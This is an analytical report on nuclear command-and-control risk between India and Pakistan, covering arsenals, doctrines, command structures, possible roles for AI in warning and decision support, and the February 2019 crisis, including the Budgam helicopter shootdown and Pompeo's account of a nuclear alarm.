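# Nuclear command-and-control risk in South Asia and the role of international obligations

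## How India and Pakistan hold and control their nuclear weapons

India and Pakistan have been rivals since the partition of British India in 1947 created both states, and they have fought several wars, most of them over the divided territory of Kashmir. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Neither has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each now has missiles that can reach the other within minutes. Each country controls its weapons through its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment used to detect an attack, bring a decision to leaders, and carry or withhold an order to use nuclear weapons. A fault in this system, or a misreading that passes through it, could start a war that neither government had chosen. The size of the danger depends on factors such as who can give the order and how close to ready the weapons are in peacetime.

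### The arsenals

Neither government publishes the size of its stockpile, so every figure is an outside estimate. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that India had about 190 warheads and Pakistan about 170 in January 2026. The Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, also estimated 190 for India in September, according to Telangana Today's *India’s nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* (2026). Hans Kristensen leads both counts, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than a match between independent estimates would be.

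Analysts estimate the size of each arsenal from the country's fissile material, then adjust for its number of launchers. India had produced roughly 730 kg of weapon-grade plutonium by the start of 2026, give or take 170 kg, which is enough for 140 to 225 warheads at about 4 kg each. The range for Pakistan is much wider. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, calculate that its uranium and plutonium could in theory supply 308 to 569 warheads. They settle on 170, mainly because Pakistan has too few launchers for more and probably keeps some material in reserve. They are less confident in this estimate than in those for most other nuclear-armed states. Their caution is justified, since in 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that Pakistan would have 60 to 80 warheads by 2020, less than half the current estimate.

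The table gives the January 2026 breakdown by Kristensen and Korda.

| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 48 warheads (Jaguar, Mirage 2000H) | 36 warheads (Mirage III/V) |
| Land-based missiles | 104 warheads, from the Prithvi-II (250–350 km) to the Agni-V (over 5,000 km) | 126 warheads, from the Nasr (70 km) to the Shaheen-II (2,000 km) |
| Submarine missiles | 12 warheads (K-15, 700 km) | None; the Babur-3 cruise missile may enter service in 2027 |
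| Other stored warheads | 26 | 8 |
| Total | 190 | 170 |

The aircraft and several of the missile types on both sides are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. India's Agni-V missile can carry up to three warheads and send each to a different target. Pakistan is developing the Ababeel missile to do the same, but it has flown successfully only a few times and is probably not in service.

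India is building much of its new arsenal in response to China. Over the past decade it has shifted spending toward longer-range weapons that appear to be aimed at China, whose stockpile of about 620 warheads is more than three times India's. Kristensen and Korda add that the rivalry with Pakistan still heavily influences Indian planning. Pakistan also has no guarantee that India won't aim the missiles and submarines it acquires because of China at Pakistan instead.

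### What each side says the weapons are for

On 4 January 2003, India's Cabinet Committee on Security, a group of senior ministers led by the prime minister, released a summary of the country's nuclear doctrine through the Prime Minister's Office (2003). India would maintain a "credible minimum deterrent" and a posture of no first use, meaning it would use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere. The reply would be "massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage". As an exception to the no-first-use pledge, India keeps the option of nuclear retaliation after a major biological or chemical attack on India or its forces.

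India's no-first-use pledge is a political commitment, a public undertaking that creates no legal obligation. A later cabinet could withdraw it with another press release. A state that breaches a binding commitment, such as one in a treaty, becomes legally responsible to the other parties under international law. Indian governments have kept reaffirming the pledge, most recently to Parliament in 2026, but doubts about it persist, partly because of remarks by Indian officials and partly because of changes in Indian weapons, discussed below.

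Pakistan has published no comparable document. Most of what outsiders know comes from retired officials, above all Khalid Kidwai, a retired lieutenant general who advises the country's National Command Authority. For years Pakistan neither endorsed nor rejected a no-first-use policy. In May 2024 Kidwai told a seminar in Islamabad that Pakistan has no such policy, and repeated it for emphasis.

Under its policy of full-spectrum deterrence, Pakistan holds nuclear options against every level of Indian attack, including conventional attack. In a 2023 speech quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, Kidwai described three tiers of weapon (strategic, operational and tactical), ranges "from zero meters to 2750 kilometers", and a choice of targets including cities, military forces and the battlefield. Part of this is still aspiration, since 2,750 km is the range of the Shaheen-III missile, for which Kristensen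 and Korda count no operational launchers.

Pakistan's shortest-range nuclear weapons worry other governments most. Pakistan built the Nasr, a missile with a range of 70 km, in response to "Cold Start", an alleged Indian plan for fast conventional attacks into Pakistan that would stop short of provoking a nuclear response. Kidwai believed that eight or nine Indian brigades, some 32,000 to 36,000 troops, would attack simultaneously within two to four days. Pakistan's reasoning is that small nuclear weapons leave India no room to fight such a war without risking a nuclear response.

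Under the two countries' doctrines, a single battlefield strike could lead to a large nuclear exchange. If Pakistan fired a Nasr at an Indian armoured column on Pakistani soil, India's stated policy would require a massive strike on Pakistan, because the policy covers attacks on Indian forces "anywhere". Kidwai has promised a "counter-massive retaliation" at least as severe. The Nasr's value as a deterrent rests partly on doubt that an Indian prime minister would order the destruction of cities in response to one battlefield explosion. That doubt is reasonable, but if Pakistani planners rely on it and are wrong, the exchange would grow from one small weapon to most of both arsenals. It is also unclear how far Pakistan has thought these steps through. A study by Sadia Tasleem and Toby Dalton, which Kristensen and colleagues cite, found that Pakistan had to some extent copied NATO's Cold War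 policy of flexible response without necessarily understanding how it would work.

Pakistani writers disagree with this gloomy reading. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability Under Pressure*, calls the arsenal defensive, specific to India and a response to a lasting imbalance in conventional strength, and complains that Europeans read it "through alarmist shortcuts". Kazmi (2026), in *Denying Space for War in South Asia*, holds that the fighting of May 2025 vindicated the policy, since nuclear weapons limited escalation while conventional forces restored the balance below the nuclear level. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026) draws the opposite lesson, because the weapons were supposed to prevent aggression at every level and India fired missiles anyway. The critics are right that the weapons did not deliver this. Kidwai had said in 2015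 that tactical weapons had "blocked the avenues for serious military operations", and strikes on air bases are hard to describe as anything less. The weapons may have kept Indian ground forces at home, which was Cold Start's whole concern, but nobody can show that India would otherwise have sent them.

### Who can give the order

A nuclear command system must ensure that weapons always work when leaders order their use and never detonate or launch otherwise. These demands conflict, and the political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem. Separate storage and a rule requiring several people's consent help prevent accidental or unauthorized use, but they also give an enemy who strikes first a better chance of preventing any reply. Backup commanders and ready-armed missiles help ensure that weapons can be used when ordered, but they create more ways for something to go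 wrong.

Under India's 2003 statement, only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise nuclear use. The national security advisor heads an Executive Council that gives the Political Council information for its decisions and carries out its directives. The commander-in-chief of the Strategic Forces Command manages and administers the nuclear forces. Rediff reported in 2003 that the ministers for defence, external affairs and finance attended an early meeting with the national security advisor, which officers called routine. They heard a briefing on a recent Pakistani decision to redeploy nuclear assets.

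Pakistan's equivalent is the National Command Authority, a body of senior civilians and officers chaired by the prime minister. It decides nuclear policy and whether to use nuclear weapons. Its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, handles the daily work and has an unusually wide remit: it drafts doctrine, plans operations, oversees weapon development and storage, and controls every movement of nuclear forces. If the Authority decided to use a weapon, the Division would transmit and implement the decision through its NC3 system. Until 2025, the army, navy and air force each had their own strategic command for delivery systems, the Division coordinated the three commands, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, a post above the individual services, acted as nuclear manager.

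Pakistan's parliament changed that arrangement in November 2025 through the 27th constitutional amendment and accompanying laws. It abolished the chairman's post and set up a National Strategic Command under an army general. It also created the office of Chief of Defence Forces, which the army chief, currently Field Marshal Asim Munir, holds concurrently. The commander of the National Strategic Command replaces the chairman in several provisions of the Army Act (National Assembly of Pakistan; The Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) and serves for three years with the prime minister's approval, according to The Express Tribune's *President signs Pakistan Armed Forces' amendment bills* (2025). An article in South Asian Voices calls this the first major change in the organisation of the nuclear forces since 2000. The prime minister appoints the commander on the recommendation of the army chief. The commander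 reports to the army chief, who also oversees a new conventional missile force.

Commentators disagree about how much Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment changes control of its nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) finds that Munir gains full command over the Strategic Plans Division. *How the 27th Amendment Shifts Pakistan Army's Military Control Over Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Indian outlet The Wire, goes further and argues that the amendment centralises nuclear authority in Munir personally. A commentary in Asia Times rejects such readings, arguing that the prime minister still chairs the Authority, the Division is still its secretariat, and the law on the Authority only needed updating to match the new job titles.

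In August 2026, Pakistan's National Assembly passed a Defence Forces Act and amendments to the National Command Authority Act while the opposition walked out, according to The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026). News Makers' *Senate and National Assembly Approve Key Defence Bills for 2026* (2026) reported the Senate's approval. Before the vote, The Quint's *Pakistan military restructure puts nuclear command under tight control* predicted that the Chief of Defence Forces would become the Authority's deputy chair and that the power to authorise nuclear use would stay where it was.

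Both camps can be right, since they are describing different things. The legal power to authorise use probably has not moved, but the command structure around it has changed. The officers who would brief the prime minister in a crisis, hold the weapons and carry out the order now answer to one person, where previously a joint chairman and separate service commands stood in between. A single chain may well be faster and less prone to garbled orders, which helps ensure that the weapons can always be used when authorised. It also removes people who might have objected. The European Union Agency for Asylum's *Pakistan Army* notes that the amendment gives the field marshal lifelong immunity from prosecution. Much would depend on whether a civilian prime minister could in practice refuse his advice.

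### Warheads in storage, in canisters and at sea

For most of their nuclear history, both countries are thought to have guarded against accidental or unauthorized use by keeping warheads away from missiles. A disassembled weapon cannot go off by accident, and a rogue officer with a launcher would have no warhead to fire. Samar Mubarik Mund, a former director of Pakistan's National Defense Complex, said in 2013 that Pakistan stores each warhead in three or four parts at as many locations and assembles it "only at the eleventh hour". Kristensen and Korda still judge that Pakistan keeps its warheads in separate storage. Mubarik Mund's statement about parts is more than a decade old, and no outsider can check it.

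Storing warheads separately also helps crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis sees an advantage in striking first. Taking warheads out of storage and fitting them takes time, and the other side may see it happening. It can treat this activity as a warning and be reassured when it sees none.

India has been moving away from storing warheads separately from its land-based missiles, or at least acquiring the means to do so. Its newer missiles are carried in canisters, sealed and climate-controlled tubes that protect the missiles and can also launch them. The Federation of American Scientists' *India's Nuclear Arsenal Takes A Big Step Forward* explains that a canister allows the warhead to stay on the missile permanently, which cuts the time to launch and removes the visible step of fitting it. India first adopted canisters for the Agni-V, whose range suggests it is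 meant for targets in China. The Agni-P, which India tested twice in 2021 but has not yet put into service, also uses a canister. It has a range of 1,000 to 2,000 km and may replace older missiles suited to targets in Pakistan.

A counterforce strike is an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang argued in 2019 that ready-armed missiles would let India attempt a full counterforce strike with little warning. Pakistani leaders who believed this would have good reason to arm their own missiles earlier in a crisis and to shorten their launch procedures. Missiles with several warheads add to the pressure because each can threaten several targets and is itself a more tempting target. Pakistan could face this pressure even if India intended no such strike, as long as Pakistan could not rule one out.

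Storing warheads apart from their missiles makes little sense for ballistic missile submarines, which are useful because they can hide. A submarine that had to return to port for its warheads during a crisis would be neither hidden nor ready. India commissioned its third such submarine, INS Aridhaman, on 3 April 2026, according to Indian press reports cited in the Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026); the government has made no formal announcement. Three submarines are roughly the minimum needed to keep one always on patrol. Kristensen and Korda now estimate that India "may have started to deploy" about 12 warheads on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols, but they stress the uncertainty of this estimate. India's World's *Is India Putting Nuclear Warheads to Sea?* notes that every earlier SIPRI yearbook had counted the whole Indian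 arsenal as stored, and that the Indian defence ministry has confirmed nothing.

INS Arihant, India's oldest ballistic missile submarine, can carry twelve K-15 missiles, which have a range of 700 km. That is enough to reach Pakistan from the Arabian Sea, but not to reach any major Chinese city from the Bay of Bengal. The longer-range K-4 could reach such cities, but it still needs testing. So if any Indian warheads are at sea today, they are probably on missiles that threaten Pakistan far more than China, whatever the submarine programme's long-term purpose.

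Pakistani and Indian think tanks have reacted differently to the SIPRI estimate. The Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS, 2026) in Islamabad describes a broad Indian shift from "recessed" deterrence, with warheads kept apart from missiles, to "operational" deterrence, with some always fitted. CAPSS (2026) in New Delhi urged care in interpreting the estimate. CISS extends its claim to land-based missiles, which goes beyond the evidence. The SIPRI figure covers one submarine and no land-based missiles, and storing a missile in a canister allows India to keep a warhead fitted but does not prove that it does. There are some signs that CISS could be right, however. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) wrote that India appeared to be "pre-mating" some warheads with missiles, and former Indian officials have reportedly told interviewers that part of the force meant for Pakistan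 could be ready within seconds or minutes. Those remarks are second-hand and unverified, but Pakistani planners would be unwise to ignore them.

If submarines make some Indian weapons certain to survive a first strike, India has less reason to fire early and Pakistan has less reason to try to disarm it. But a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio and hard to recall.

### The question of pre-delegation

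If the capital has been destroyed or cannot reach its forces, someone else must be able to order retaliation, or an enemy could win by hitting the leadership first. One answer is pre-delegation, which gives commanders below the top leadership the authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. This makes it much more likely that a country can retaliate after such an attack, but it also raises the risk of mistaken or unauthorized use.

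With Pakistan, the argument centres on the Nasr, whose 70 km range means that its launchers have to stand near the front, where an Indian advance could overrun them or cut their communications. A commander would have a strong motive to fire before losing the weapon, and headquarters would have a motive to grant permission early. American officials have worried about this since Pakistan introduced battlefield weapons, and the US government reportedly drew up contingency plans for taking control of Pakistani warheads if the state lost it. In October 2022 President Joe Biden said Pakistan's nuclear command lacked "cohesion", which Islamabad immediately rejected. Official US concern seems to have eased. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported in 2018 that Pakistan was improving its nuclear security, and its 2025 assessment mentioned battlefield weapons but no danger of escalation or loss of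 control.

Pakistani officials say that authority to use nuclear weapons is centralized and will remain so, and no public evidence shows that they have delegated it. But this assurance is more convincing for peacetime than for war. The Nasr missile is useful only if its warhead is moved to the field before or during an Indian attack. From then on, separate storage no longer provides a physical barrier to use, and control depends on whatever codes and orders bind the crew. Pakistan has not disclosed what those are or whether they would change as Indian troops came closer.

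India attracts less of this suspicion, somewhat undeservedly. Its 2003 statement reserves authorisation for civilian leaders, but also records that the Cabinet Committee on Security approved "alternate chains of command for retaliatory nuclear strikes in all eventualities". The government has never said who is in those chains, or whether a military officer could end up heading one. Submarine patrols make the question more pressing, because a captain who has lost contact with Delhi after an attack must have some instructions.

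### Four ways a nuclear war could begin

Nuclear doctrines are written for deliberate use, in which leaders understand the situation and choose to fire. Pakistan's threat to stop an Indian armoured thrust with a Nasr missile and India's threat to retaliate are both threats of deliberate use.

Inadvertent use also involves a real order from a country's leaders, but they give it because they have misread events or because fighting has escalated beyond what either side intended. The cause could be a false report of incoming missiles, or entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share bases, sensors or communications, so that an attack on one threatens the other. Kristensen and Korda point out that a state that bombs a dual-capable missile unit in a conventional war may destroy nuclear weapons without meaning to, and that its opponent may mistake the strike for the start of a disarming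 attack. They also note that a state has no reliable way to tell whether an approaching dual-capable missile carries a nuclear or conventional warhead until it lands.

Accidental use occurs when a technical fault or handling mistake causes a launch or explosion without anyone giving an order. Unauthorised use occurs when someone deliberately fires a weapon without the authority to do so, such as a field commander who decides against waiting for orders from the capital.

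Storing warheads separately from their delivery systems guards well against accidents and rogue commanders. It does less to prevent inadvertent use, because it only delays a launch, and the delay ends once the warheads have been moved. In a serious crisis, both governments might move them early as a precaution, which would remove that protection when confusion is greatest.

### Where artificial intelligence could enter

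NC3 is a chain of tasks, and software could take over some part of nearly all of them:

- At the sensors, programs could sort radar, satellite and sonar signals and classify what they show, including whether an object is a missile.
- In intelligence, they could combine satellite images, intercepted messages and reports from the field into one picture of what the other side is doing with its forces.
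- In advice to leaders, a decision-support system could rank or interpret this information and suggest responses, while leaving the decision to a person.
- In communications, software could route messages around damaged links or watch the network for intruders.
- At launch, it could in principle select targets or release a weapon itself.

The last of these causes the most public alarm but is the least likely to happen soon. Kristensen and Korda report that specialists assume AI in nuclear forces today mostly does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and is not used for launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. They describe this as an assumption, and every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret.

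*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) surveyed official and technical sources and found Indian AI task forces and envoys reluctant to discuss nuclear applications of AI, let alone make commitments about them. China and the United States jointly affirmed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political commitment of unclear scope. Human control in the narrow sense requires only that a person decides on nuclear use. A leader who decides within minutes, relying on a machine's warning and a machine's list of options, meets that requirement. States differ on whether human control should also cover the warning and the advice. Because India and Pakistan are neighbours with so little time to decide, most of the risk of inadvertent war between them lies in those earlier stages.

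### What a nuclear war would do

The best-known estimate of the consequences comes from Owen Toon and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India portend regional and global catastrophe*. They modelled a war in 2025 in which India uses 100 weapons against cities and Pakistan uses 150. Between 50 and 125 million people die from the immediate effects, depending on whether each weapon has an explosive yield of 15 kilotons, 100 kilotons or something in between. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15.)

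The lower end of the yield range looks more plausible on present evidence. India's and Pakistan's 1998 tests showed yields of up to 12 kilotons. Kristensen and Korda say India may since have reached perhaps 40 kilotons, but they find no public evidence that either country has fielded thermonuclear warheads, the usual route to much larger yields. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2019) likewise puts most Pakistani weapons at 5 to 12 kilotons and some longer-range ones at up to 40. The number of weapons is also high for Pakistan, because firing 150 at cities would take nearly its whole stockpile of 170, and 24 of those warheads belong to the Nasr, which cannot reach much beyond the border. Even so, a war with half as many weapons would kill tens of millions.

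Famine after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill many more people than the weapons kill directly, most of them far from South Asia. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the surface for years. Toon and colleagues calculated that 16 to 36 million tonnes of soot would lower the average global temperature by 2 to 5°C, with recovery taking more than a decade. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection* (Lili Xia and colleagues, 2022) models the effects of several such wars on crops and fisheries. In its scenario with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons, 27 million people die directly and about 255 million have no food by the end of the second year. With 250 weapons of 100 kilotons, more than two billion have no food. Both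 estimates assume that international food trade stops and that everyone who eats gets only the minimum needed to survive.

The famine estimates depend on how much soot rises high enough to stay in the atmosphere, and physicists disagree about that. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018) simulated the fires from a 100-weapon war in detail. They found that most of the soot stayed low, where rain would soon wash it out, with little effect on the global climate. Toon and others replied that the simulated district held too little to burn and that dense South Asian cities would produce far stronger fires. The dispute does not affect the estimate of tens of millions of immediate deaths, but it does affect whether a war between India and Pakistan would also be expected to starve people far from both countries.

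## The February 2019 crisis

In February 2019 a suicide bombing in Kashmir led within two weeks to air strikes by both India and Pakistan, the capture of an Indian pilot and reported threats of missile attack. Two mistakes during the crisis are directly relevant to the risk of inadvertent war. On 27 February Indian air defence crews shot down one of their own helicopters. That night, according to the US secretary of state at the time, each country came to believe that the other was preparing its nuclear weapons.

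### From Pulwama to the pilot's release

On 14 February a suicide bomber killed 40 members of India's paramilitary Central Reserve Police Force in an attack on their convoy in the Pulwama district of Indian-administered Kashmir. The Pakistan-based militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed responsibility. India had responded to some earlier attacks with more restraint. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* reports that Pakistan took first steps to investigate and arrest suspects after militants raided the Pathankot air base in January 2016. In 2019 Prime Minister Narendra Modi faced a general election within weeks and was under pressure to retaliate.

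On 26 February Indian jets bombed what India called a Jaish-e-Mohammed training camp at Balakot, in Pakistan, outside the disputed territory of Kashmir. Pakistan said there was no such camp in the area and that the bombs exploded on an empty hillside. Satellite images later showed no significant damage, though India maintains that the raid succeeded.

Pakistan retaliated the next morning with at least two dozen fighters, according to The Week (2020). Their bombs fell close to an Indian ammunition depot and a brigade headquarters across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, according to Mohan's *AFT upholds court of inquiry into Srinagar chopper fratricide case of 2019*. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman. Within hours, videos of him bloodied, blindfolded and handcuffed had spread on social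 media. India says he had first shot down a Pakistani F-16. Pakistan denies losing any aircraft, and outside assessments support the denial. The dispute was still in the news when Varthaman left the air force seven years later (Hindustan Times, *Abhinandan quits the IAF*, 2026). The two countries had little chance of agreeing on the evening of the battle about which aircraft had been shot down, since they still disagreed seven years later.

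Reuters reconstructed the next few hours from the accounts of diplomats and officials, most of them anonymous, in a report that Voice of America carried in March 2019. On the evening of 27 February, India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, spoke over a secure line to Asim Munir, who then led Pakistan's main intelligence agency and now heads its armed forces. Doval told Munir that India would not back off from its campaign against militants and was prepared to escalate. A Pakistani minister and a Western diplomat in Islamabad separately described an Indian threat to fire six missiles at targets in Pakistan. The minister said Pakistan had promised to answer each missile with three of its own.

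An Indian official told Reuters that India was not aware of any such threat, and The Pioneer reported the denial under the headline *India rejects report of missile threat to Pak during tension*. Other evidence favours the Reuters account, at least on what Pakistan believed. On 28 February, well before Reuters published, Prime Minister Imran Khan told parliament that there had been a threat of missile attack the night before, that it "got defused", and that the army had stood ready to retaliate. Ajay Bisaria, India's high commissioner to Pakistan at the time, later wrote in a book that Pakistan feared an imminent attack that night and that Khan tried to telephone Modi around midnight. Pakistan's Foreign Office called this claim "surprising", though its spokesperson had not read the book (Syed, 2024, *Pakistan terms Indian diplomat’s claims on Balakot strike ‘surprising’*). Doval may have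 threatened less than Pakistani leaders heard. As officials relayed it on a tense night, a general warning of escalation could have turned into a report of a specific plan of attack.

Reuters found no suggestion that the missiles were anything but conventional. Pakistani radar crews would have struggled more to be sure of that if India had fired a dual-capable missile.

The US national security adviser, John Bolton, spoke to Doval by phone during the night, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called both governments. Bolton and Pompeo were in Hanoi for President Donald Trump's summit with North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. They wanted Pakistan to release the pilot quickly and India to withdraw the missile threat. According to the Pakistani minister, China and the United Arab Emirates also intervened. Khan announced the release on the afternoon of 28 February, and Pakistan sent Varthaman home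 the next day.

### The helicopter shot down near Budgam

Shortly after 10 a.m. on 27 February, an Indian Air Force Mi-17 helicopter was returning to its base at Srinagar, less than ten minutes after taking off. The air battle was going on about 100 km away. A missile from the base's Israeli-made Spyder air defence system brought the helicopter down near Budgam. All six air force personnel on board and a civilian on the ground, Kifayat Hussain Ganie, died. The Indian Ministry of Defence's *Crash of Air Force Helicopter* (2019), a written answer to parliament, calls it "a case of mistaken fratricide" in a "war-like situation".

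Air forces use a transponder called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) to prevent such accidents. A ground station sends an interrogation signal, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft answers it. The Mi-17's transponder was off, although a general order had since July 2017 required every Indian military aircraft north of latitude 32°N, an area that includes all of Kashmir, to fly with it on. The Srinagar base habitually kept transponders off. ThePrint's *IAF probe confirms 27 February Budgam chopper crash was caused by friendly fire* cites sources who gave two reasons: the transponder interfered with civilian aircraft transmissions, and an enemy could use it to identify the aircraft in battle. Both reasons are understandable, but the practice left the base's missile crew without its main way of recognising friendly aircraft.

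The missile crew saw a slow, low-flying object on radar and took it for a drone. Air traffic control was in contact with the helicopter and knew it was coming back. According to a defence ministry official whose remarks The Wire reported, controllers had asked it to return when they should ideally have sent it somewhere safer. The inquiry found "vital gaps" in communication between ground staff and the helicopter's crew, and one of ThePrint's sources described a complete lack of coordination between the controllers and the missile crew. The air force's automated command network, which monitors aircraft coming from Pakistan, had not classed the helicopter as an enemy.

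Bhartesh Singh Thakur of The Tribune reported the timings from a later court martial. The base's chief operations officer assigned the object to the missile unit at 10:10, when it was 23 km away, and the missile struck at 10:14. The missile's flight took about 12 seconds, according to The Pioneer, and the helicopter's crew had no means of knowing they were under attack. Time was short, but the officers probably had more of it than they thought. A helicopter needs more than five minutes to cover 23 km, and one call to air traffic control would have identified the object.

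The air force's inquiry described a system failure and also blamed individual officers, two according to ThePrint's sources and at least four according to The Hindu. Two officers challenged the inquiry, but the Armed Forces Tribunal upheld it. In April 2023 the court martial found the chief operations officer, Group Captain Suman Roy Chowdhury, guilty on five of nine charges, which included letting the helicopter take off without IFF and failing to monitor its position. It ordered his dismissal and severely reprimanded the senior air traffic control officer. ThePrint's *Military Court orders dismissal of IAF officer for shooting down own chopper* reported that the dismissal still needed the air force chief's confirmation and that a High Court order had blocked it from taking effect. The air force accepts that it shot down its own helicopter, and the legal dispute is over personal blame and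 procedure.

The Indian Air Force took seven months to admit publicly that it had shot down its own Mi-17 helicopter. In October 2019 its new chief, Rakesh Bhadauria, called the shootdown a "big mistake", as ThePrint reported in *IAF chief admits Mi17 crash was a 'big mistake'*. The journalist Ajai Shukla had written that the air force was under instructions to hold back the inquiry's findings until after the election, but The Wire notes that the air force denied this. Such a delay could be dangerous in a crisis if it also kept the truth from national leaders. An Indian prime minister who believed Pakistan had shot down the helicopter would have had seven more deaths to avenge when deciding that night whether to escalate.

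Most of the technology that could have prevented the shootdown was old, and the transponder was already on board. A shared display could have shown the missile crew what air traffic control knew, and an electronic lock could have stopped them from firing at anything the command network had not marked as hostile. An officer told The Week that the air force was also examining whether the Israeli missile could have avoided the Russian helicopter if the two had been compatible. However, a lock would create a small-scale version of the always/never problem, because the crew would be unable to fire at a real intruder that the network had missed.

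Better sensing might also have helped. Software that recognised the radar signature of rotor blades could have shown the crew that the target was a helicopter and not a drone, but not whose helicopter it was, because Pakistan also flies Mi-17s. If engineers had programmed the system to treat a silent transponder as a sign of an enemy, it would have misidentified the helicopter as hostile faster than the crew did.

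At Srinagar, officers fired at an aircraft that the automated network had not classified as hostile. This was the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. It is unclear whether the officers saw the network's classification or would have trusted it. They were expecting an attack and interpreted an ambiguous object as part of one. Officers watching for nuclear missiles in a crisis would also be expecting an attack, and a mistaken report from them would go to leaders deciding whether to retaliate.

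### Pompeo's account of a nuclear alarm

Pompeo described the night of 27–28 February in his memoir *Never Give an Inch*, published in January 2023 and quoted in The Wire (2023). A call woke him in Hanoi. His "Indian counterpart" believed that Pakistan had begun preparing nuclear weapons for a strike, and told him that India was considering its own escalation. Pompeo asked him to do nothing until the Americans could sort things out. He then reached General Qamar Bajwa, Pakistan's army chief, who said the Indian claim was untrue but believed that India was preparing its own nuclear weapons for deployment. By Pompeo's account, he and the US teams in the two capitals needed "a few hours" to persuade each government that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. He does not claim to know how close they came to one, but writes that "it was too close".

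Neither government confirmed the story when the book appeared. India's foreign ministry had not commented by the time The Wire published its article. The Indian foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, objected to a different passage, in which Pompeo insulted Jaishankar's predecessor, Sushma Swaraj. When a reporter asked Pakistan's Foreign Office about the claim, the spokesperson called it "the personal account of one individual", according to the Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of the Press Briefing by the Spokesperson* (2023). The spokesperson praised Pakistan's restraint and accused India of "war hysteria", but neither confirmed nor denied the nuclear alarm. The US State Department said Pompeo was speaking as a private citizen, according to Oneindia's *US distances itself from Mike Pompeo's claim*.

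These responses are weak evidence either way. India objects on principle to outside mediation with Pakistan, so it had little reason to confirm that Americans had calmed it down. Pakistan did not want to look careless with its weapons. A commentary from CISS, the Islamabad think tank, called it debatable whether the US had averted a nuclear war, and gave much of the credit to Pakistan's military response and its policy of full-spectrum deterrence. This argument about who ended the crisis does not settle whether the alarm occurred.

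Parts of Pompeo's account have good support from 2019. On 5 March that year, the State Department said that Pompeo had led the diplomacy directly and had spoken to both foreign ministers and to Doval. According to the Reuters report, Bolton spoke to Doval by telephone during the same night. Khan's speech and Bisaria's book both indicate that Pakistan feared an attack. But none of this evidence mentions nuclear preparations. Pompeo is the only witness for that part of the story, and he was writing four years later about his own success.

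The caller's identity is also unclear. Pompeo's counterpart was Swaraj, a woman, but he refers to the caller as "him". He also writes that his original counterpart was not an important figure in Indian foreign policy and that he worked more closely with Doval. The caller may have been Doval, or Pompeo may have merged two conversations. The caller's identity matters because Doval, as head of the Executive Council of India's Nuclear Command Authority, would have been far better placed than a foreign minister to know what Indian intelligence had seen. Pompeo does not describe what that was in the passages that The Wire quotes.

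The missile scare and the American calls almost certainly happened. The nuclear alarm is plausible, but it rests on one man's recollection. Reuters found only conventional threats, though both accounts could be true if each side saw the other preparing missiles and misread their purpose. If Pakistan moved dual-capable launchers to carry out its promise to answer each Indian missile with three, Indian analysts could have mistaken this for preparation for a nuclear strike, and Pakistani analysts could have made the same mistake about India. This is conjecture, since neither country has disclosed what it moved that night. If it is right, both governments could have sincerely but wrongly believed that the other was preparing a nuclear strike, even with all their equipment working properly.

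Better surveillance could have reduced the doubt. Both countries were thought to store most warheads apart from their missiles, so frequent images of the storage sites might have shown that nothing was leaving them. Even then, an analyst would have had to know where all the sites were and trust that the other side had not moved warheads unseen. Software that combined images and intercepted messages would have relied on the same ambiguous launcher movements, and it could not have shown what Bajwa or Modi intended. It might have helped an analyst find an innocent explanation, or it might have brought the alarm to leaders sooner and made it seem more precise than it was.

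It also could not have made Islamabad believe an Indian assurance. India and Pakistan had hotlines and were talking through their intelligence services, but Reuters reported that those talks included warnings of escalation. Joshua White, a former White House official, told Reuters that leaders in both countries had long been confident they could understand each other's signals and de-escalate at will. That confidence looks misplaced if, as Pompeo reports, each needed a third government to convince it that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. The Americans had a few hours to convince them because neither side had yet fired a missile. After a launch, the other side would have had only minutes to decide what was coming.

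## The missile India fired into Pakistan by accident in March 2022

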